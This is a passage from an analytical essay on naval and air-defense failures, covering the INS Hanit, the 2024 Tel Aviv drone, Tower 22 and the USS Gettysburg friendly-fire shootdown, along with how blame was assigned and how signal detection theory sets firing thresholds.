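The danger to friendly aircraft was therefore probably a real concern, though it may not have been this officer's reason. The Navy later explained that he had sincerely believed the ship was in no danger. One of Kessner's sources found it understandable that a captain would not keep everything on full automatic with Israeli jets overhead. But as with the Stark's Phalanx in standby, the risk to friendly aircraft does not explain giving up the system's help altogether.

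The Hanit is a clearer case of under-reliance than the Stark, because somebody switched off a machine that would probably have helped. But no one reported that the officer doubted the Barak would work. Like the Stark's officers, he seems to have doubted that there was anything for it to shoot at. (Defenses can also be down for quite different reasons. The U.S. Naval Institute recalls that in 1982 an Argentine missile hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield while the ship's use of satellite communications was degrading its electronic detection system.)

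### What the crew knew about Hezbollah's missiles

The officer's belief matched the Navy's official estimate. According to Kessner, planners generally assumed the danger zone off Lebanon extended about six kilometers from shore, just beyond the range of an anti-tank missile. The Hanit was roughly 14 to 16 kilometers from shore, well outside that zone.

The estimate was wrong, and some people in the military had reason to suspect it. Military Intelligence said it had told the Navy about Hezbollah's anti-ship missiles in 2003, while naval officers said they had not known, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack*. Maor's committee found no precise intelligence about the weapon, but it found that the Navy had enough information to suggest that Hezbollah might have one.

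The Jerusalem Post reported that an officer acting on a "gut feeling" raised the possibility on the morning of the attack. Senior officers on the ship told him the threat was "imaginary and groundless".

Missing information therefore explains much of the decision to switch off the Barak, but not why the officer kept the decision to himself. He could have told the captain without endangering any aircraft. Maor's committee cited his silence as an example of an "inadequate culture" on board, and the crew's failure to report the radar fault is another. Kessner adds that the Navy had built these corvettes to sail out, attack and return quickly. The long blockade instead kept a small crew, led mostly by junior officers, close to full alert for days, which makes the lapse easier to understand.

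Telling the captain about the shutdown might not have saved the ship. Senior officers on board had already dismissed the missile threat that morning, and if the captain agreed with them, he might well have approved the shutdown. In that case, the officer was still at fault for not reporting it, but reporting it would not have changed the outcome.

### Whether the Barak could have saved the ship

The Navy's commander, David Ben-Bashat, argued that the missile would have hit even if all the Hanit's instruments had been working. He said two other ships had detected it but had mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. The Jerusalem Post reported, however, that the committee had concluded the Navy should have stopped the attack.

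Ben-Bashat's argument depends on the Hanit's crew making the same mistake as the other crews, who first thought of jets, and on the ship waiting for a person to approve the shot. If the Barak had been in automatic mode, it might have fired regardless of what the crew believed. The Hanit's crew would also have seen the object coming straight at them, which the other crews presumably did not. And the other crews may have thought of jets first because the Navy had told them not to expect missiles. If so, their mistake shows how much damage the Navy's estimate did and doesn't establish that the attack was unstoppable.

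Automatic mode was a difficult choice because trained crews could not tell this missile from a friendly jet on their instruments. A Barak set to fire on anything that looked like the missile might also have fired on a jet.

### Penalties by rank

Dan Halutz, the military's chief of staff, announced the penalties after Maor's committee had reported. Katz, in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*, and Greenberg, in *Officers reprimanded over Hanit vessel incident*, give the details. (The Israeli Navy uses the same rank names as the army.)

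| Position | Rank | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of the Navy | Major general | None |
| Head of naval intelligence | Colonel | Reprimand |
| Commander of the Hanit's class of warships | Colonel | Reprimand |
| Captain of the Hanit | Lieutenant colonel | Reprimand, and no combat post in his next assignment |
| Electronics officer | Junior officer | Removal from his post and a ban on serving aboard naval ships |

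A second junior officer faced similar proceedings. Halutz expelled nobody from the service.

The penalties went higher up the ranks than in the Stark case, reaching the captain's superior and the officer responsible for naval intelligence. But a senior officer told Greenberg that the response was far too weak and that the Navy's commander "came out clean".

Reprimands also damaged careers much less than in the Stark case. The head of naval intelligence, Ram Rotberg, soon took command of the main naval base in Haifa, and the defense minister later chose him to lead the Navy, according to Israel Hayom's *Officer rebuked for missile boat disaster named new navy chief*. Defense officials defended the choice as proof that capable officers could advance after making mistakes. The electronics officer had less room to advance because he was banned from ships.

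The Washington Examiner concluded that the failure was "not the ship's, but the crew's", citing the Barak's success rate of more than 95 percent in simulations and live tests. Elish's moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. Blaming the crew did protect the technology's reputation, but the Barak does not seem to have been at fault. The electronics officer had full control over whether it was on, though not over the estimate that made switching it off look harmless.

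If he had instead left the Barak in automatic and it had shot down an Israeli jet, investigators would probably have called the setting reckless. They would have known that the sky was full of friendly aircraft and that the Navy considered the missile threat imaginary. The penalties might well have been heavier than the ones Halutz imposed. The officer who raised the alarm that morning would have been a weak defense witness, since he had only a gut feeling to offer.

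Halutz told commanders to work from "strict operational assumptions" whenever they lacked precise intelligence, in effect to prepare for any threat they could not rule out. Doing so would have protected the Hanit, but it also means keeping weapons readier to fire around friendly aircraft. The Winograd Commission (2008), the official inquiry into the war, warned that fear of criticism might instead lead people to prefer inaction. Inaction would not have spared officers on a ship like the Hanit much criticism, since the Navy had just punished a crew for leaving its defenses inactive.

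### The Tel Aviv drone

At 3:12 a.m. on 19 July 2024, a drone launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv. It killed Yevgeny Ferder, 50, and injured several others. Fabian (2024), in *IAF tracked drone that hit Tel Aviv for 6 minutes*, reports that the Israeli military believed the Houthis had modified an Iranian model, the Samad-3, to carry less explosive and more fuel. The drone flew more than 2,000 kilometers in over ten hours, crossing Egypt and then approaching at low altitude from the Mediterranean.

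The air force detected the drone and followed it for about six minutes, but nobody classified it as a threat, so no sirens sounded and no one tried to shoot it down. Over the same period, the air force was tracking and shooting down another drone approaching from the east. The Jerusalem Post adds that the military had not tracked the Tel Aviv drone consistently because different radars covered different sectors. Both accounts could be right if the six minutes were the last part of an interrupted track.

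The military attributed the failure to "human error". Its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, denied that anyone had mistaken the drone for a friendly one but did not say what they had taken it for.

An air force official gave a fuller explanation three days later. Lappin and Binnie, in *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*, quote him as saying that the system identified the drone but that it was "misclassified or classified as a non-threat target by a human error". Air force operators interpreted the radar data themselves instead of relying on automatic classification, and they discounted harmless contacts such as birds, clouds and civilian aircraft. The official therefore used "human error" to mean a wrong judgment at that step.

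The radar had detected the drone, but there was no automatic classification for the operators to distrust. There is also no sign of a policy of restraint, since the operators had not got as far as deciding whether to fire.

Missing information played some part. The drone had a longer range than the air force expected, and it came from the west, as most civilian aircraft bound for Israel do. But the official also said that it was flying much lower than an airliner and that the air force had anticipated attacks from that direction, so the operators might have recognized it. These facts make the word "error" fair, but "human error" could mean either that the operators were careless or that they were trying to follow two threats at once, and the facts do not show which.

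It also draws attention away from the decision to leave classification to people. Automatic classification might have caught the drone, but it can also mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, as it did when Patriot computers labeled a British bomber a missile. The air force accepted full responsibility as the country's aerial defender, according to Ynet's *'Bad incident': IDF says drone detected but not shot down*. Neither Fabian nor Lappin and Binnie name an operator or report a punishment.

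If the operators had classified the contact as hostile and the air force had shot down an airliner, the reaction would almost certainly have been much worse. This too is an inference. Critics would have pointed out that civilian aircraft normally approach from the west, and the operators could only have answered that this one was flying unusually low.

But the operators could have marked the contact as suspicious instead of ignoring it or destroying it. That might have allowed the air force to sound the sirens or send a fighter to look. The worst likely result of a mistake would have been a false alarm in the middle of the night. Like the Stark's crew, they had a cautious option, if six minutes was long enough to use it.

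### Ramon Airport and Tower 22

A similar failure followed on 7 September 2025, when another drone from Yemen hit the passenger terminal at Ramon Airport in southern Israel. According to the air force's preliminary findings, reported by The Jerusalem Post (2025), its systems detected the drone, but it was not identified as hostile, so neither the interceptors nor the sirens were activated. There was no sign of a malfunction. If operators were still classifying contacts themselves, as they had been in 2024, this implies another human error, though the findings do not mention an operator.

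The air force had less excuse this time. Israel National News reported that the drone was no different from others Israel had intercepted. As in Tel Aviv, the air force was busy with other targets, intercepting three more drones near the Egyptian border as this one struck. *Drone intercepted near airport; sirens sound in Dimona* (Zilberstein, 2025) reports that the air force shot down another drone near the airport the next day, but only after two failed attempts. Recognizing a drone correctly therefore does not guarantee stopping it, but it did allow the sirens to sound.

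Inattention is better documented at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan where a drone killed three soldiers on 28 January 2024. The US Army's findings became public in 2025. Just after 4 a.m., the base received a report that a militia-linked Telegram channel had posted about plans for a drone attack, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). At 5:31, an unknown object appeared on the operations center's screen, approaching from the south. The watch team was following an American drone as it came in to land, and had its surveillance camera pointed at that drone. A low whirring sound followed about four minutes later.

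Investigators concluded that the attack was probably preventable and blamed failures ranging from complacency and indecision to outright negligence, according to Iran Times' *Drone Attack That Killed 3 US Troops in Jordan* (2025). Some failures were above the watch team's level. Army headquarters for the region had refused the base's request for an air defense system, so the base had only electronic equipment for disabling or diverting drones. Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan* adds that one bereaved family heard four officers faced disciplinary action, but the investigation does not identify them.

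The watch team was hardly in a double bind, because using its jammers by mistake would probably have meant losing an unmanned American drone at worst. This is also an inference, and the jammers might not have stopped the attacking drone. But someone could still have woken the soldiers asleep in their housing units.

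## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a cruiser fires on friendly jets and its captain is blamed

Early on 22 December 2024, five months after a Houthi drone reached Tel Aviv, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Less than a minute later, they fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived.

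The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with the names, any punishments and many of the conclusions blacked out. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, the head of a different carrier group, oversaw it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The most detailed public chronology is *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who worked from the redacted report. It misdates the report's release, but its times for the shots are within a minute or two of those in Air Force Times. The times below are in UTC, so the date is still 21 December.

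### The strike on Yemen and the Houthi response

The carrier Truman entered the Red Sea on 14 December to take over the campaign against the Houthis, who had been attacking shipping there for about a year. The Gettysburg joined it four days later. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, also commanded air and missile defense for the strike group (the carrier and its escorts). His ship ran the missile defense, but an officer aboard the Truman controlled the fighters, so the two ships had to agree on which aircraft were in the air and where.

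The group launched its first strike on Houthi positions at 1817. The Houthis responded earlier than the cruiser's crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones. Commanders kept some of the strike jets in the air to provide extra defense and refueling. Hodges told investigators that this change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

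According to Shukla's chronology, the strike jets had landed by 2151, but two fighter patrols, some refueling jets and a radar plane were still in the air. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, so they had no innocent explanation for a fast contact heading toward the group.

### Two missiles in about 40 seconds

At 2323 the cruiser detected two incoming tracks. Hodges, his tactical action officer and the officer in charge of air defense handled them. A minute later the crew announced on the radio that they were engaging the first track and fired a Standard missile at it. Shukla describes this decision as self-defense. The crew fired at the second track about 40 seconds later.

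The first jet was a refueler passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's landing controllers. They saw the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a drone. They ejected once it turned toward them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind, at 5,000 feet. Its crew saw the explosion, called mayday and lit the afterburners when another missile headed toward them. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as about 100 feet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, and none of the published accounts explains why.

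A helicopter was approaching the Gettysburg's deck at the time. Nobody told its pilots about the engagement, and the first launch dazzled them through their night vision goggles. The crew fired the second missile while the helicopter was still close by, which suggests they had lost track of it as well as the two jets.

### The faulty systems and what the crew knew

The Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), and had several ways of recognizing a friendly jet, but most of them were unreliable that night. The table draws on Shukla, Air Force Times, TWZ and an essay by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. His essay, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* (Station HYPO, February 2025), relies on unnamed sources and was published before the investigation came out.

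| System | Purpose | Condition that night | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF, Mode 5 | Get an encrypted reply that only friendly forces can give | Five failures and resets in the five hours before the shots | Some of the crew, but not the operators on duty or the strike group |
| Link 16 | Share the position and identity of each friendly unit | Down for about three hours that evening, and unreliable for weeks | The crew had reported outages, but the operators on duty believed it was working |
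| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Combine radar data from several ships and aircraft | Not working, according to Eyer | The ship's crew, who did not report it, according to Eyer |
| SPY-1 radar | Detect and track contacts | Reduced coverage for the helicopter until shortly before the shots | The crew, who had reduced it on purpose |
| E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | Watch the airspace from above | Radar trouble | Not stated |

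The IFF was the most serious problem. The ship's log recorded an average of 11 failures a day in the previous week, and the strike group's standing orders required fully working IFF on every American ship. Shukla calls the crew's failure to report the last five failures a direct violation of those orders. The Navy's formal definition of an equipment "casualty", which Shukla quotes, gives the crew a partial excuse because it covers only faults that a crew cannot correct within 48 hours. A sailor who cleared the fault with a reset might have thought there was nothing to report, though that is harder to believe when the fault returned an average of 11 times a day.

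The watch in the combat information center also changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, so the F/A-18s appeared to them as unknown contacts.

Without knowing about the fault, they could badly misjudge what a missing reply meant. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a crew thinks a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile before it sends an IFF query. If the equipment misses one friendly jet in 100, silence leaves about a 1 percent chance that the contact is a jet. If the equipment misses half of them, the chance is one in three. An operator who didn't know about the fault could therefore reason correctly and still become far too confident that the contact was a missile.

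The reduced radar coverage probably made things worse. When full coverage returned, jets that had been flying for some time could have looked like new contacts, as a low-flying missile does when it comes over the horizon.

The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown," and the crew concluded that they were missiles. The ship's computer does not seem to have labeled them as missiles, whereas the Patriot software did make that error in 2003. The crew relied too heavily on the absence of a friendly reply. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as citing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

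According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile shot and will not fire if the target gives a valid reply. This final check used the same faulty IFF as the original identification. A captain who believed the IFF was working could easily have taken the ship's ability to fire as further evidence that the target was hostile.

### Warnings that did not reach the captain

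Some people on the cruiser and the carrier apparently knew, or had known, that the contacts were friendly. Eyer describes three of them:

- An operator on the Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the crew reduced the radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, somebody labeled it a "Vampire", the Navy's code word for an incoming missile, and the operator did not stop the engagement.
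- Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions. He seems to have reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer, a type of fault Eyer says the Navy had known about since 2021.
- Someone on the Truman said over the air defense radio that the jet was a friend, but not forcefully or often enough for anyone to take notice.

The investigation is consistent with this account, though it does not publicly confirm every detail. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes its finding that watchstanders (the sailors and officers on duty) across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". TWZ adds that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

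The strike group's staff on the Truman could also have stopped the shots. The group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own authority unless a superior overrules him. This is much like an automatic mode with a veto, with another ship's captain in place of the machine. The staff had very little time to object to the first shot, because the Gettysburg announced the engagement in the same minute it fired.

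At 2325 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in before the second shot. This seems demanding, since he had about 40 seconds. The criticism is fairer if Eyer is right that people on the carrier knew all along that the first jet was friendly. The staff would then have had a reason to object as soon as they heard the announcement. The five minutes without an order are much harder to excuse, because even though both missiles had been fired, nobody on the carrier could be sure the cruiser would not fire again.

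### Findings from the captain to the fleet

The investigators criticized Hodges most, although the public version of their report does not name him. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. They said Hodges had "low situational awareness", meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around his ship, and that his team could not help him regain it. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him.

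According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG deployment*, investigators also faulted others on the cruiser and in the group, up and down the chain of command, for missing red flags, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy expects "forceful backup" from its crews, which means speaking up, insistently if necessary, when somebody senior is about to make a mistake. The watchstanders were trained and certified in this but did not do it that night. The investigators acknowledged that physical and psychological factors may have impaired the crew's understanding.

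The strike group had also given its ships little chance to learn to work together. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships on the East Coast had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out that something did not work and try another way.

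The same separation affected planning for the strike. The cruiser's crew took no part in it and had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which fighters and ships would hand off targets to each other. Members of the watch team did not understand when the strike would happen or how the jets would return.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation, included himself among those at fault. He wrote that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and training. The investigation publicly criticized two admirals, whereas the captain of the Stark had complained that his inquiry did not go high enough.

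### Whether the captain's decision was defensible

The case against Hodges depends mostly on what he could have done before the tracks appeared. Shukla reports that his ship had left port with known problems in its IFF, Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability. The investigators held it against him that he had been able to understand and reduce the weaknesses in his equipment and crew. He was responsible for defending the whole group, and nobody was better placed to make sure each new watch knew which systems had been failing.

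The tracks themselves should also have raised doubts. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" indicated friendly aircraft but does not list them. Speed and height are likely candidates. An anti-ship missile at Mach 0.9 flies at about 600 knots near the sea, twice as fast as the first jet, which was also at 2,000 feet and approaching a carrier to land. If the cruiser's displays showed this correctly, the contact was a poor match for a sea-skimming missile. (The public accounts do not give the speed and height on the displays, so this argument is weaker than the equivalent one about the Vincennes, whose tapes investigators had.)

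Hodges had also called to complain that commanders had kept jets in the air that he had expected to land. This could count in his favor, because he saw the danger of a changed plan and said so. But knowing about the change also gave him a particular reason to doubt that every friendly aircraft had landed.

The best point in the crew's favor is that they did not cause some of the equipment faults. Eyer writes that the Navy delivered the ship's command software with serious faults it did not disclose. IFF replies, electronic warfare reports and the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16 could get stuck. If so, a jet could have been transmitting its identity without the cruiser's crew seeing it. A Navy official later confirmed part of this to reporters, saying that the IFF problem "was across the board" and not limited to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million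 correcting Aegis deficiencies.

The crew had seen the IFF fail repeatedly, so an undisclosed fault cannot fully explain the engagement. Eyer goes too far when he says the faults made it inevitable that night, because by his own account several people could have stopped it by speaking up. He also criticizes the crew, calling its performance in pre-deployment training substandard. He asks why the Navy certified the ship anyway, and suggests that the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back.

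The tactical situation also gave the captain reason to fire quickly. Eyer says the group was under "Air Warning Red", which required the defending ships to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly." Under that rule, a captain would naturally fire on a silent contact that was approaching. If he had held back and the contact had been a missile, he would have had to explain why he let it through on a night when the group had already shot down two.

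Hodges probably had a cautious option, even though this looks like a double bind. The first jet's crew was already talking to the carrier's landing controllers, so asking the Truman about jets on approach might have settled the matter in seconds. The investigators thought he had enough time, but this is unclear because no public account gives the range of the tracks at 2323.

Eyer predicted that the Navy would hold up a "sacrificial captain" to avoid awkward questions about everyone else. Contrary to his prediction, the investigation also criticized the staff, the group's commander and the equipment. The Navy's shorter public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), comes closer to what he feared. It attributes the shootdown to poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and mentions no faulty equipment. The Aviationist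 writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it lists the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later. Elish's moral crumple zone describes the Navy's summary well, since readers would blame people and not Aegis, but it describes Hodges less well because he had hours to deal with failures that his crew had already logged.

### What could have excused the shot

The investigators did not say what would have changed their minds. Judging by their reasons, evidence that Hodges could not have known his equipment was unreliable might have done so. The stuck messages might count as such evidence if the Navy had never told him about them. The IFF failures would not, unless his crew had hidden them and he had no reasonable way to find out. Even then, investigators could have asked why the log did not reach him.

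The captain would have had a stronger defense if he could have shown that he knew about the faults and had compensated for them. He could have reported the IFF as unreliable, had every new watch briefed on it, and required a voice check with the carrier before firing on an unknown contact near its landing path. If the Truman had then told him that no jets were on approach, the error would have been mainly the carrier's, and his decision to fire would have been much easier to call reasonable.

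He might also have been excused if there had been no contrary evidence or no time to look for it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly in that situation. The investigators found that there was enough information and enough time on the Gettysburg.

Whether Hodges met the investigators' standard depends on whose information they meant, because some sailors apparently knew things they never told him. The investigators who excused the captain of the Vincennes judged him only by what had reached him, and Hodges might well have passed that test. If he was instead judged by what his ship and the group knew, he could pass only by running a team that brought such information to his attention. The Gettysburg investigators seem to have leaned toward this second test, because they counted it against him that he had been able to correct the crew's weaknesses.

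Most of these excuses depended on work done before 2323. After that, asking the carrier was probably the only way left for the captain to save both the jet and his case.

### Accountability and the captain's departure

Hodges left the Gettysburg on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. Air Force Times and TWZ write that he "was relieved", which can sound like a dismissal, but the Navy also uses the word whenever a successor takes over from an officer. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses it in this ordinary sense and does not mention the shootdown.

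The available evidence indicates that Hodges's departure was routine. He had taken command in February 2023, so he had nearly completed a standard two-year tour. The investigation was still under way. Navy officials said he was leaving under regular circumstances and on schedule, according to Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025). They could not immediately say whether he had received the usual end-of-tour award or where he was going next.

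The Navy treated the captain of the Truman differently. The carrier collided with a merchant ship on 12 February, causing no serious injuries, and the Navy removed Captain Dave Snowden eight days later. It said publicly that it had lost confidence in his ability to command, which it has never said about Hodges.

Hodges's departure was routine, but the Navy could still have punished him later. Eyer predicted that Hodges's career was over even though the Navy had not fired him. When the investigation came out, a senior Navy official told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved", and that senior commanders had reviewed them and found them appropriate. He refused to give details, saying, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Nobody outside the Navy can therefore tell whether Hodges received a reprimand, whether junior sailors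 were punished more harshly than he was, or whether either of the criticized admirals faced any penalty.

Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know who had been held accountable. Some of the aviators' account of the shootdown had spread on social media months before the report came out. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing another shootdown or holding anyone accountable.

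## Why no firing threshold prevents both kinds of failure

The Stark's captain lost his career over defenses that never fired, and investigators faulted the Gettysburg's captain for firing too readily. A crew's firing threshold is the probability of attack above which it fires. As long as attackers and harmless aircraft sometimes look alike, no threshold can rule out both kinds of failure, even one between the two captains' levels of caution. Some thresholds do far less harm than others, but a crew can eliminate one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

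### How the two errors trade off

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to analyze electronic signals, and researchers have since applied it to many other yes-or-no questions. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives examples ranging from whether a patient has cancer to whether a plane intends to attack a ship.

Suppose a crew could combine what it knows about a contact, such as its speed, height, heading and radio silence, into a single threat score. Attackers would usually score higher than harmless aircraft, but an attacker on an ordinary route may score low, and a friendly jet with a broken transponder may score high. If the crew fires on everything above a cutoff, raising the cutoff spares more harmless aircraft but lets more attackers through, and lowering it does the reverse.

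Swets and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified test for glaucoma, in which healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A doctor who treats every reading of 10 or more as glaucoma misses no diseased eye but raises false alarms for many healthy ones. Treating only readings above 40 as glaucoma prevents all the false alarms but misses many diseased eyes. In another of their examples, a radiologist lowers the threshold for following up a mammogram from a 5 percent chance of cancer to 2 percent. This catches 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but raises false alarms for 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20.

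Better evidence reduces the overlap but rarely removes it. Scurich (2022) notes that an algorithm that picks out airline passengers for extra screening will give some dangerous people the same score as some harmless ones, however accurate it is. In air defense, the attacker also has a reason to keep the overlap large, because a missile or jet that resembles ordinary traffic is harder to stop.

### The rule for firing

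Let *p* again be the probability that a contact is a threat, *F* the loss from a false engagement and *M* the loss from a missed one. If the crew fires, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it holds fire, its expected loss is *pM*. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a missed engagement and a false one are equally bad, the crew should fire when an attack is more likely than not. If a missed engagement is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to a 5 percent chance of attack.

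Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it by weighing the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* describes the threshold as the probability at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. *M* is therefore the difference that firing would make if the contact were a threat. If the weapon would stop the attack only half the time, *M* falls by half and the threshold rises.

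### A worked example

The U.S. Naval Institute counted 330 Iraqi missions before the attack on the Stark, which makes the base rate one attack in 331 approaches, or 0.3 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship's warning system sounds for 95 percent of attacks and 2 percent of harmless approaches. In 331 approaches, it would sound an average of 0.95 times for an attack and 6.6 times for harmless aircraft. About 13 percent of its warnings (0.95 of 7.55) would therefore be for attacks.

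Now suppose that a successful attack would kill 37 people, as it did on the Stark, and that only lives count. If the contact might be a friendly jet with one person aboard, *F* is 1 and the threshold is 1/38, or 2.6 percent, so a crew that hears the warning should fire. If the contact might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, as on Iran Air Flight 655, the threshold is 290/327, or 89 percent, and the crew should hold fire.

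The table compares three policies over 331 approaches, assuming that every shot hits and stops any attack. The last two columns give the average number of deaths, excluding attackers.

| Policy | False engagements | Missed attacks | Deaths if harmless aircraft carry 1 person | Deaths if they carry 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on every approach | 330 | 0 | 330 | 95,700 |
| Fire on every warning | 6.6 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 1,916 |
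| Never fire | 0 | 1 | 37 | 37 |

Each correct policy still fails regularly. When the harmless aircraft carry one person, firing on warnings loses the fewest lives, but about seven shots in eight kill a friendly pilot, and one attack in 20 gets through without a warning. When they carry 290 people, the best policy is never to fire, and every attack succeeds. An investigator who examined only one of these failures would find a crew that had either killed a friendly pilot by firing on a 13 percent chance of attack or ignored a correct warning.

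In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why healthy bodies produce so many false alarms, such as panic when there is no danger. If fleeing from a possible lion burns 100 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 percent. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 escapes are unnecessary. Fleeing needlessly wastes only a little energy, while a missile fired by mistake may kill someone, so a crew needs a much better reason to tolerate false alarms.

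Swets and colleagues also give a formula that shows how strong the evidence has to be. In effect, a crew should fire only if the evidence is more likely to come from an attacker than from a harmless aircraft by a factor of at least

(harmless approaches ÷ attacks) × (*F* ÷ *M*).

To justify firing, a warning must be about 9 times as likely to sound for an attack as for a harmless approach if the aircraft is the one-person jet (330 × 1/37), and about 2,600 times as likely if it is the airliner (330 × 290/37). The warning in the example is 47.5 times as likely, which is more than enough for the jet but far too little for the airliner.

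The Stark's crew could not have known the exact base rate of attacks, because they had seen none on American ships in the 330 earlier missions. But the exact rate matters little here. Firing after a warning makes sense if at least one approach in about 1,800 is an attack when the aircraft is the one-person jet, and at least about one in seven when it is the airliner.

If the crew also doesn't know which sort of harmless aircraft it might be looking at, it should average the possible losses, not the two thresholds. If a harmless contact is equally likely to be the jet or the airliner, the average loss is 145.5 lives and the threshold is 80 percent, far above 46 percent, the midpoint between the two thresholds. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) find a similar pattern in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*. In their example about cycling to work in uncertain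 weather, the best cutoff for the average loss differs from the average of the best cutoffs. In the naval example, even a small chance of an airliner reverses the decision, because the crew should hold fire if more than about 1.5 percent of the harmless aircraft that set off the warning are airliners.

### Why crews silence warnings

With attacks this rare, an operator will probably hear several false warnings before a real one. There is about an even chance that the first five will all be false. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found the same problem with collision warnings in cars.

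Swets and colleagues cite a more extreme case, an explosives detector for airline luggage. It would catch 95 percent of bombs and wrongly flag only 5 percent of other bags, but analysts estimated that it would produce five million false alarms for every bomb it caught. These figures imply that roughly one bag in 95 million contains a bomb.

Operators who hear many false alarms may start to ignore them, a reaction that *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls the cry-wolf effect. According to Swets and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision warnings on airliners shut down because they badly distracted pilots and controllers. The Stark's operator silenced his missile alarm for a similar reason.

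An alarm's value depends on what the crew would do after hearing a warning, so it can be worth keeping on even when most of its warnings are false. In the one-person jet example, silencing the alarm raises the average toll from 8.5 deaths to 37, because the crew no longer has enough evidence to fire on anyone. In the airliner example, the crew should hold fire even after a warning, but a 13 percent chance of attack is still a very good reason to call the pilot and get the weapons ready.

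Designers can raise an alarm's threshold so that it sounds less often. More attacks will then fail to trigger it, but people may respond better to the warnings that remain. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research in which a person with an alarm did better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate was fairly low. An alarm that is too sensitive can therefore lead to more missed attacks. Even so, Swets and colleagues wrote in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms. One possible reason is that buyers expect more blame for a missed danger than for a false alarm.

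Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which people regained trust in automation only slowly after it failed. Where the faults were systematic, trust suffered until operators understood the pattern and learned to work around it. This suggests that a crew will be less likely to switch off an alarm if it knows which harmless contacts usually trigger it. Very reliable systems have the opposite problem. The same report cites evidence that the more reliable automation has been, the more harm it does when it fails.

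### How blame moves the threshold

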